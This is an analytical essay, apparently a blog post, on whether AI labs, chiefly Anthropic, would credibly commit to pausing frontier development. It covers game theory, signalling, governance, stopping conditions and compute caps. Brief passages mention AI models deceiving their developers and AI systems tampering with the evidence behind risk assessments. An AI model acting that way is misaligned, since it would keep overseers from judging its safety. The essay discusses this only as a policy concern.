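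The claim that a pause is infeasible is no surprise, since he has said before that stopping is "just not possible" because of foreign adversaries and the trillions of dollars that investors have at stake. In the game, this means *p* is low. A lab can believe that *p* is low and still want a shared pause.

Calling a pause undesirable is a different claim if he means a pause that everyone keeps. The worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear if inspectors could confirm that those states had stopped too, but the other two reasons would remain. A worldwide pause would delay the benefits of AI everywhere, and it would prevent less harm if people can build AI safely. These reasons lower the 4 that a shared pause scores in the assurance game. If it scored 3.5, the lab would need to be 80 per cent sure that its rival would stop before pausing itself. If it scored less than 3, the lab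 would race even if it were certain that the rival had stopped, and below 2 it wouldn't want even a perfectly verified agreement.

Amodei may have been rejecting an indefinite halt while still favouring a temporary one, which would fit with Anthropic's June statement about slowing down or pausing temporarily. In the same November essay, he writes that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. He also proposed legislation that would set speed limits on AI progress. On this reading, his preferences are consistent, since he prefers a shared slowdown to a race, and a race to a permanent stop. But he wrote "stopping or pausing" without saying whether he meant a pause by one company, one country or everyone.

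Zvi thinks the remark about authoritarian states refers to a pause by America, or by Anthropic, that China doesn't join. He passes on Scott Alexander's request that Amodei state his view of a pause that included everyone. If Amodei thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable provided all relevant parties took part, Zvi wants him to say so. Zvi presumes Amodei would oppose even that, and in that case wants him to say so and admit that his other objections are enough on their own.

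Alexander has reason to ask because, as Zvi summarises his position, a global pause would be the best plan and having careful companies build powerful AI is only the fallback. Someone who holds that view can defend Anthropic for racing now, but the defence is much weaker if the company would turn down an offer of a global pause.

The request is also unusually easy to grant. Amodei wouldn't have to stop anything or sign an agreement with a competitor, and a statement about what governments should do is very different from the output restrictions that worry Felstead. His answer might upset investors, and a plain "yes" would make it harder to back out later, but these drawbacks are small compared with those of a pause. Until he answers, the claim that Anthropic would join a pause if everyone else did rests mostly on its June statement.

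### Is it a coordination problem at all?

Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic doesn't depend on the assurance game, because he denies that the race is a coordination problem. This seems odd at first, since Anthropic justified its February 2026 policy, which he led the work on, by appealing to a collective action problem.

The two can be reconciled if they describe the preferences of different labs. Karnofsky allows that slowing down might be a good idea for Anthropic if it could be assured that the rest of the industry would behave similarly, which is the preference of a lab in an assurance game. He doesn't find that condition plausible, because he thinks some of the other labs would rather win. On this account, Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did, but some of them would keep racing even if the others slowed down.

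If he is right, reciprocal pledges would do no harm but little good, because the rivals are unwilling to stop and reassurance wouldn't change that. Only rules that bind unwilling labs would help, which is also Amodei's argument for regulation. But an outsider can't easily tell a lab that would stop from one that blames its rivals for a race it wants to run, because either can say it would stop if the others were as reasonable as it is.

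Some of the evidence has changed since Karnofsky wrote in February. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September proposal, which is more support than Karnofsky seems to have expected from competitors. But they endorsed a slower pace rather than a pause, and OpenAI's commitment to evaluators was the only promise among them that required a sacrifice.

A lab could learn more by stopping first, because its rival would no longer have to guess whether the lab will stop. If the rival has assurance-game preferences, it now does better to join, because a shared pause scores 4 and racing alone scores 3. If it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, because racing alone scores 5. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is the kind that joins. When pausing alone scores 0, stopping first is worth 4*r* on average, which beats the 2 from a continued race when *r* is above 1/2. When a quick restart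 raises the score for pausing alone to 1.5, *r* only has to be above 1/5, which is much lower than the chance the lab needs when both must decide without knowing what the other has done.

Irving's proposed limited pause is based on this logic, and a company could also fit such a pause to its existing teams and projects. Lifland applies the same logic to countries, and wants a pause partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating.

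The 1/5 figure, like the rest of the arithmetic, applies to a single rival. A lab with four rivals would need each to be about 67 per cent likely to join. If Karnofsky is right about the companies just behind the frontier, at least one of them would keep racing, and under these assumptions that would be enough to end the pause.

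## What would a pause promise prove about a lab?

A lab that would stop in the face of danger and a lab that never would can publish the same promise. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, describes the general problem that a person can't credibly reveal what she privately knows if others know she has a reason to misrepresent it. A promise to pause is informative only if a sincere lab, meaning one that puts preventing a catastrophe ahead of its commercial position, would be more willing to make it than an insincere one.

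### Why cost makes a signal believable

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. Each unit of education costs a productive worker 1/2 and any other worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education, and 1 to everyone else.

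A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, which is worse than 1 if *y* is above 1. A productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is better than 1 if *y* is below 2. So if employers require a level of education between 1 and 2, only productive workers will get it, and it will identify them even if it taught them nothing.

A promise to pause could sort labs in the same way. Let *B* be what a lab gains by promising, such as trust and recruits. Let *t* be the chance that the danger appears, *e* the chance that the lab can't get out of its promise when it does, and *L* the lab's own estimate of what stopping would cost it. The promise is worth making if

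*B > t × e × L*

*L* is usually lower for a sincere lab, because it values the safer world it gets in exchange for the lost revenue. Suppose *B* is 5, *t* is 1/2, and *L* is 8 for a sincere lab and 20 for an insincere one. If neither lab can get out of the promise, the expected loss from making it is 4 for the sincere lab and 10 for the insincere one, so only the sincere lab makes it. If a lab could get out nine times in ten, the expected losses fall to 0.4 and 1. Both labs then make the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it.

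Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how someone might gain by limiting his own options. For example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house could sign an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it. The buyer gains from the bet only because he can't cancel it and the seller knows this.

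### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing if they keep their word, whereas sunk costs can't be recovered whatever happens next.

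A promise to pause is a lab's attempt to tie its own hands. Holding back the first version of Claude in 2022 was a sunk cost, because Anthropic could never recover the revenue it might have earned in those months. The training delay Amodei announced in November 2026 was also a sunk cost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his explanation that the time was mainly for improving the security of the model weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend).

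CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*. The study treats a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and a large investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. It also describes instalment costs, which a company keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can partly recover. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an instalment cost if it does pay for them over five years. CSET lists work on making models easier to interpret as a reducible cost, since it may bring returns later.

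A sacrifice that also benefits the company is harder to interpret. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising troops costs money and also improves a state's chances if war comes. A state can sometimes bluff successfully in his model, unlike in models with only one of these effects. Better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets and reassures its customers, so an insincere lab might have paid for some of it anyway. A delay that cost more and helped the business less would be better evidence of the company's motives.

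Political scientists also distinguish showing your intentions from binding yourself. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating the two, which people had often confused. A sunk cost may reveal a lab's motives without limiting what it does next. A promise the lab couldn't escape would limit its conduct whatever its motives, so outsiders would have less need to know whether its leaders were sincere.

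### How much does a refusal show?

Suppose an observer begins by thinking that a lab is as likely to be sincere as not. If 60 per cent of sincere labs would make a binding promise to pause, and 10 per cent of insincere labs would, then 40 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second would refuse. After a refusal, the chance that the lab is sincere is

*(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31*

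So the refusal lowers the observer's belief that the lab is sincere from 50 to 31 per cent. An insincere lab gives up less by making a promise it can revoke. If half of the insincere labs would make such a promise, a refusal lowers the belief only to 44 per cent.

A sincere lab might also accept the argument that a lone pause makes the world more dangerous. In the earlier example, this could raise its *L* from 8 to 16. A binding promise would then have an expected loss of 8, more than the 5 the lab would gain. If, for this reason, only 15 per cent of sincere labs would make the promise, a refusal lowers the belief that a lab is sincere only slightly, to 49 per cent.

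| Promise | Sincere labs that would make it | Insincere labs that would make it | Belief in sincerity after a promise | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Revocable | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Binding, and half of sincere labs accept the case against lone pauses | 37.5% | 10% | 79% | 41% |
| Binding, and nearly all sincere labs accept that case | 15% | 10% | 60% | 49% |

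These rates are invented, but they show where critics and defenders disagree. Critics who treat a refusal as damning assume that most sincere labs would promise to pause. Someone who thinks that thoughtful, sincere people often reject unilateral pauses should learn much less from a refusal. Karnofsky and Alexander are clearly such people, since both want AI to be safe and doubt that a careful lab should stop alone.

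Anthropic is a harder case because it made the promise and then withdrew it. The promise was revocable, so an observer who began 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was sincere should have moved only to about 55 per cent in 2023. Suppose 40 per cent of the sincere labs that made such a promise would later drop it, compared with 70 per cent of the insincere ones. The withdrawal would lower the observer's confidence to 41 per cent. If 60 per cent of the sincere labs would drop it, because they had also come to think the promise was a mistake, confidence would fall only to about 51 per cent.

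But even if a refusal shows almost nothing about a lab's motives, it leaves outsiders without the protection a binding promise would give them.

### What could make a promise bind?

Anthropic's own policy binds it weakly, since the board can amend it, as it did in February 2026. Anthropic does let staff report violations anonymously, gives the board quarterly updates on those reports, and about once a year commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These checks make it harder for Anthropic to break the policy secretly, but they don't stop it from openly changing the policy.

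The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. If those directors refused to loosen the pause rule, it would stay in place. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board majority could.

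That majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to the appointment. In a dispute with the founders over a pause, the trustees might therefore have only three directors they could count on.

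The trust's powers might also not survive a serious dispute. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that a large enough majority of stockholders could change them without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the founders and employees together could still overrule the trust under the new structure. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

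Delaware law does little to force Anthropic to pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This would help them defend an expensive pause to shareholders. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this corporate form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. The directors could therefore pause or decide that the public benefits more if they carry on.

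Contracts could do more. A lab could deposit money with a third party and agree to forfeit it if it trained past a stated danger level without approval, much like Schelling's house buyer. A contract with rivals would run into the antitrust problems Felstead describes, but one with an independent auditor or a charity would be less risky. Anthropic has not announced any contract of this kind.

Anthropic's largest known contracts make pausing harder. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to pause for a few months. But it would be paying for a lot of computing power while its products fell behind. This makes a long pause a stronger signal if it happens, but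 a promise of one harder to believe.

California's SB 53 gives the state some power to enforce company promises. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The company also writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic covers its duties under the law in documents separate from the RSP, so California may not be able to enforce the RSP's promises to delay.

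Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so investors might be able to sue Anthropic if it told them it had a firm rule to pause and didn't intend to follow it. It hasn't told them anything that definite. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee they will be right. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports a warning that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

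Investors are also poorly placed to enforce a pause. They would generally have to show that they had lost money, and a company that broke a promise to stop would probably have made them money, at least until something went wrong. The filing also doesn't commit Anthropic to much. thezvi reads it as saying that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Five weeks after filing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its own pretraining, so its disclosures to investors were a poor guide to what it would do.

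Embedded evaluators can't order a lab to stop, but they can tell people that it has broken a promise. A public promise constrains a lab only if someone notices when the lab breaks it, and today outsiders mostly have to rely on the lab's own reports or on leaks. Giving evaluators full access would make a quiet violation much riskier, but they don't have it yet.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that neither Anthropic's own policy, its customers, the partners that supply its computing power, its public shareholders nor the trust can currently impose a pause on the company. That seems right, although the trust would come close to having that power if it could choose the seventh director alone.

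A company that refuses to promise a pause today is usually refusing a promise that could be revoked, so 44 per cent is a better guide than 31 to what the refusal itself shows. A critic can reply that labs have had years to devise a binding promise and haven't done so. That is also evidence, but it is weaker than turning down a binding promise that somebody had drafted.

### Should a lab want to be bound?

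Anthropic's defenders say that weak promises are better than strong ones that force a company to do something foolish. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses' crew tied him up before a danger he knew about and untied him once the ship had passed it. A lab writing a pause rule in 2023 knew much less about the dangers ahead, at a time when language models were essentially chat interfaces, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky objects to rules written years ahead for this reason.

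In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. But the ability to tie hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has committed in public may have too much to lose by backing down. A lab that promised a pause could similarly be stuck with it after it no longer made sense.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the escape clause when it needed to. GovAI thinks that would have been worse than dropping the promise openly, because it would have rewarded the company for claiming that its models added little risk even when that wasn't true. But GovAI doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending deployment would alert others the way a pause would.

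The danger of getting stuck is a good argument against a rigid promise to stop, but a company can bind itself in many other ways. Anthropic could require the trustees' consent before loosening the policy, or give the public 90 days' notice. It could then still correct a bad rule, but it would be harder to drop a good one under pressure from a product launch. GovAI suggests other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing or investment for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

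Refusing one of these commitments would be stronger evidence against a lab's sincerity than refusing to promise a pause, because the lab couldn't justify it by arguing against stopping alone. If 90 per cent of sincere labs and 50 per cent of insincere ones would accept such a commitment, a refusal would lower the probability that a lab is sincere from 50 to 17 per cent, while an acceptance would raise it to 64 per cent. Anthropic has accepted some commitments like this, including embedded evaluators and the trust's right to approve outside reviewers. It has not given the trust a veto over changes to the policy.

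## Can a mission to build AI safely be shown to have failed?

Outsiders can't know what Anthropic's leaders intend, but they can ask what would make those leaders admit that their plan wasn't working. If nothing would, critics have a more serious complaint than the missing promise to pause, because nobody can hold a company to its mission if no outcome would count as failure.

### A plan with a forecast inside it

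The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the Sun would bend passing starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have shown it was wrong. Popper thought that the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, took no such risk. If one man drowns a child and another dies trying to save one, Adler could explain both by the man's need to prove that he dared to do it.

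A critic could say much the same about the Race to the Top. Anthropic can say the strategy is working if rivals copy its safety practices, and if they don't, it can say their carelessness makes its presence at the frontier even more important.

Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, thought scientists were right not to abandon a theory at the first bad result. They protect its "hard core" by adjusting the assumptions around it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos considered an adjustment healthy if it predicted something new that turned out to be true, and a bad sign if it only explained away the last failure.

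In Lakatos's terms, Anthropic's hard core is the claim that a careful company at the frontier makes AI less dangerous for everyone. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause and kept that claim. Lakatos wouldn't have condemned this in itself, but he would have asked what the new version predicts. Karnofsky predicts that if other companies start publishing similar risk reports, Anthropic's example will pressure them to make theirs good.

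These ideas apply to a company only by analogy, because a mission is a plan, which can be unwise or unsuccessful but not false. But Anthropic's plan contains a forecast. Amodei writes that by building AI carefully, the company could make the overall risk lower than it would have been without Anthropic. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to make the comparison. He also writes that the company's track record validates the strategy, citing times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but they don't show that its existence has lowered the risk. A catastrophe caused by one of its own models would refute the forecast fairly conclusively, but too late for the knowledge to be of much use.

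### What a stopping condition needs

Outsiders therefore need an earlier sign that the plan is failing, and a decision that follows from it. A usable stopping condition has four parts:

1. An event that people outside the company can observe.
2. A threshold, fixed in advance, for how much of it is too much.
3. Someone other than the decision-maker who judges whether the company has crossed the threshold.
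4. A stated consequence.

Medical researchers use conditions like this when they appoint an independent committee, as they often do, to look at a drug trial's results partway through. The rules might require the committee to recommend stopping if the difference in deaths between the two groups is so large that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The drug's maker may be free to ignore the recommendation, but it would struggle to claim afterwards that the results had looked fine.

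| | Observable event | Threshold | Outside judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The RSP's 2023 pause rule | Yes, a model's results on set tests | Yes, set early to leave a margin | No, Anthropic ran the tests and could rewrite them | Yes, training stops until safeguards are ready |
| Risk Reports and Roadmap (2026) | Partly, through published reports and dated goals | For some goals, but not for overall risk | In some cases, and only to comment | Anthropic must explain itself, but need not delay |
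| "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | No, the event is a change of mind | No | No | Yes, Anthropic stops |

The 2023 rule lacked only an outside judge. The later versions relied more on executives' judgement and also weakened the first two parts. None of the three versions lets anyone outside the company trigger the consequence. Anthropic still has its two promises to delay, but they depend on rivals' actions as well as on the danger, so they are a poor test of whether the company can build AI safely.

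### "We would stop"

Amodei's sentence combines the most drastic consequence in the table with the weakest trigger. He put it in parentheses within his third reason for not pausing, his belief that AI can be built safely.

Popper pointed out that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists. The next drug might cure the common cold even if every earlier one failed, and the same is true of methods for making AI safe. So Amodei could keep believing that a safe method exists after any number of failures, without contradicting himself. But a single attack would refute the claim that a particular model, with particular safeguards, won't attack outside computers. A stopping condition needs to depend on claims that can be refuted in this way.

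Anthropic could state in advance what would count as failure. For example, it could promise to halt pretraining for six months and publish the evidence if a named outside evaluator catches two new models in a row deceiving their developers more than a stated number of times. Those failures would be strong evidence that the company's current methods weren't working, and a good enough reason to stop and look for better ones, even though they wouldn't prove that safe AI is impossible.

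Changing its mind would also be extremely expensive for Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company's shares began trading eleven days before the essay came out, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Even if its leaders are honest, they may need overwhelming evidence to conclude that the business rests on a mistake.

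In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that a company's promise to stop later, once things become dangerous, is hard to believe. Westover argues that a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now gives others a better reason to join in, and worries that a pause with no set date would take people by surprise and leave governments too little time to reach an agreement.

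Even so, the sentence has some value, because employees and journalists would quote it back to Amodei if he ever said publicly that he no longer thought AI could be built safely. They could not do this if he kept the change of mind to himself.

### Why labs distrust hard thresholds

A serious reply from the labs is that a strict stopping condition makes the measurements it depends on less reliable. Karnofsky felt pressure of this kind on Anthropic's risk assessments when a finding of danger could have forced a long pause.

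Suppose a company rates the harm from missing a real danger at 100 and the burden of the extra safeguards that follow a report at 5. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 5 per cent likely to be real, because 0.05 × 100 = 5. If a report also forces a long pause, and the total burden rises to 60, the company will report only when the danger is more than 60 per cent likely to be real.

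The same evidence leads to different reports under the two rules, and an all-clear is much less informative under the strict one. Under the mild rule, it means the company thinks the chance of danger is at most 5 per cent, while under the strict rule the chance could be 50 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and how to read an unclear result.

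Karnofsky's second complaint is that people start following the letter of a rule. Anthropic's security standard emphasised preventing the theft of model weights, so the company put a lot of effort into measures such as limiting how quickly data can leave its network. He thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

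He also argues that a hard threshold does least to restrain the companies that most need it. A company that adopted one for show would drop it when it began to hurt, while a company that took safety seriously would be stuck with the distortions in the meantime.

The science is also too weak to determine exactly where the threshold should be. For biological weapons, a rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped Anthropic when it entered Karnofsky's grey zone in May 2025, while one requiring proof of danger would still not have stopped it by February 2026. Anyone who writes a stopping condition has to choose between these rules, and the choice could change the stopping date by years.

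Anthropic concedes much of this in its February 2026 policy. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It also raises a problem that drug trials don't have. AI systems may do much of the research behind a future risk assessment, in which case Anthropic says assessors should consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

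This reply is strong against a rule under which the company both judges the danger and loses from a pause. It is much weaker against a rule with an outside judge, because an assessor who loses nothing from a pause has no reason to wait for 60 per cent. Anthropic more or less agrees, saying that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. But it wants this for all frontier developers together, and hasn't accepted it for itself alone.

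### Goals that a company can miss

Anthropic now relies on publicity instead. Its Roadmap sets goals it describes as ambitious but achievable, and it keeps old Roadmaps online so readers can see what has changed. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, and each Risk Report has to cover missed goals. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews to provide most of the pressure. He compares the old thresholds to aiming for a world record, which may make a runner slower than aiming for a personal best.

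Anthropic could visibly miss the goals in its Roadmap, but those goals test the company's diligence more than its forecast. It could meet every one while its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. According to WPXI, the testing group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Unless the goals speed up too, meeting them will show less and less about whether safeguards are keeping pace.

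The Risk Reports come closer to testing the forecast. Each one requires Anthropic to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks the benefits justify that danger, and review decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Readers can compare the reports over several years to see whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk is rising, as it did in August 2026. But Anthropic makes the estimates itself, and it hasn't said how high one would have to be for it to stop.

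Outside reviewers could fill part of the gap. Under the February policy, they receive a nearly complete copy of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days. They can't have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and they may criticise it freely as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. However, Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need. It has also said it wants to experiment with using reviewers earlier.

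Karnofsky says Anthropic was cautious because the public would probably believe an unreasonable reviewer, and the company would have little recourse. Independent reviewers are scarce partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations, and some employees could become major donors to those organisations.

Even a good reviewer can only give an opinion. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra despite the testers' doubts that Rodriguez describes, because it didn't have to act on their verdict.

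### Pacing by safety case

In the autumn of 2026 Amodei proposed something closer to a complete stopping condition for the whole industry. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a system of checkpoints, under which a model that reached a set capability level could not advance or go on sale without evidence of certain safety properties. In November he added that the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

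In the general approach Westover calls "safety-case-based pacing", auditors would examine each safety case, a developer's structured argument that its model is safe. A developer that didn't convince them would have to halt until it had dealt with their concerns. In principle, this has all four parts of a stopping condition, but Westover thinks it is the wrong way to slow down at present.

One objection to the rule is that unsafe releases are only one of the dangers. Even if a company could correctly predict whether releasing a model would cause direct harm, thieves could steal the model, or the methods behind it, before any release. Westover compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be slower than expected. The rule might also encourage companies to keep models private and avoid tests in which the models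 might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Amodei's version partly addresses this, because he wants security to improve along with capability and would let the government block internal use. Regulators could also set thresholds early, as Anthropic tried to in 2023, so that companies would start slowing down well before their models became dangerous.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors who took this seriously would block every such model, and the scheme would amount to a ban. Westover expects instead that pressure to keep going would lead auditors to accept weak arguments, and that companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Auditors without clear standards might also favour some companies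 over others. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable, but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

For now, the group prefers limits that don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Westover suggests banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for that research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and then move most of that power away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for that work from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent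 cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

A cap like this has an observable event, a threshold and an outside judge, and a law could supply the consequence. But Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Auditors would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, though that is much easier than proving that a new kind of mind is safe. TechTrenches criticises Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses new models to improve later ones on this point, since the company exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts.

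A cap would not show whether the mission was succeeding, because it would restrict a lab that had learned to build AI safely just as much as one that hadn't. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that a well-run system based on risk "would be ideal". Part of the reason, it said, was that such a system would reward companies for agreeing to use safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them advance when the evidence was good. But it worried that the system would depend on subjective assessments, which a malicious or incompetent government could abuse. Westover would therefore start with the limits and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

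## What does each view predict that labs will do?

No outsider can yet make a lab stop, so anyone who wants to know whether it would stop has to judge by its behavior. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking beyond stated commitments, because outsiders often lack the power to demand the promise they want and may struggle to tell whether a company has kept it. A company's everyday business also gives some indication of whether to trust it. But conduct is informative only if different kinds of lab would behave differently, so it helps to predict what each kind would do before looking at what any lab has done.

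### Three kinds of lab

Three quite different labs might refuse to promise a unilateral pause.

A branding lab wants to win the race and uses safety to sell itself. Its leaders may believe everything they say about the danger, but they adopt a safety practice only when the recruits, customers or goodwill it brings in outweigh its drawbacks. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic, describes the company in roughly this way, as more a lab racing on capabilities than an organisation that puts its mission first.

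An assurance lab would stop if it were sure its rivals would too. Because it isn't sure, it races, and it could move very fast. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any lab destroys the long-run gains every lab hopes for, but labs also compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival. Three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. These figures are illustrative, because the paper sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Still, if labs with so much to lose from a catastrophe can race this fast, speed alone doesn't identify a branding lab.

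A careful builder thinks that developing AI with good safeguards is better than pausing, even if everyone keeps the pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment research would stall during a pause, and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them. Some people also opposed a six-month pause because of the build-up of better chips that worried Hassabis, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls compute overhang.

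In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the most likely versions of it would be a huge setback for safety. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes his case point by point, he expects such a pause to be unilateral and to lack measures such as export controls. This objection applies only to a badly designed pause, so a lab that had no other objection would join a good one, which would make it an assurance lab.

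A careful builder also has to believe that safeguards can work without much extra time. In the *Prizes* model, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent when every racing lab is required to devote a 25 per cent share to safety, and to 4.1 per cent with coordination. A careful builder would therefore have to reject some of the model's assumptions.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did, which is the position of an assurance lab. If Amodei meant a pause by everyone when he called pausing undesirable, his position was that of a careful builder.

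### Drift

An assurance lab can become a branding lab without deciding to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a lab might respond to a rival's new capability by rushing out its own model and cutting short planned safety tests. When other labs do the same, they all spend less on safety than they would like, and their positions in the race hardly change. Public companies also have to show investors progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition could push labs into a race to the bottom "whether deliberate or not".

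Each of these decisions may be defensible, and the staff may still sincerely hold the views they joined with. The sign of drift is that the lab loosens a rule when a rival gets close and doesn't tighten it when the pressure eases. An assurance lab would tighten it again, because the rival was its only reason for loosening it.

### The predictions

A drifting lab would begin by behaving as the table predicts for an assurance lab and end by behaving like a branding lab.

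| What the lab might do | Branding lab | Assurance lab | Careful builder | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a binding law that costs it something | Only if the law costs rivals more | Yes, if it binds rivals too, including a law to pause | Yes for safeguards, no for a general pause | Yes, but support for regulation in general does not |
| Make a reciprocal pledge | Only a vague one, or one it can break unnoticed | Yes, with named rivals and checks | To meet shared safety standards, but not to stop | Yes, if the pledge is specific |
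| Spend on verification | Enough for good publicity | A lot, including on ways to check that labs have stopped | A lot on checking safeguards, little on checking a pause | Partly, depending on what it pays for |
| Slow down when far ahead | No | Yes, to use its lead for safety work | Yes, for as long as the safeguards need | Separates a branding lab from the others |
| Relax its rules when a rival closes in | Yes | Often, but it restores them later | Only rules it thinks add little safety | Weakly, unless it restores them |
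| Disclose unflattering facts | When it has to | Yes, especially evidence that could persuade others to stop | Yes, especially failures of safeguards | Separates a branding lab from the others |
| Respond to a rival's pause | Carries on and tries to win customers | Joins, once it can check the pause | Carries on with its safeguards | Separates an assurance lab from the others |

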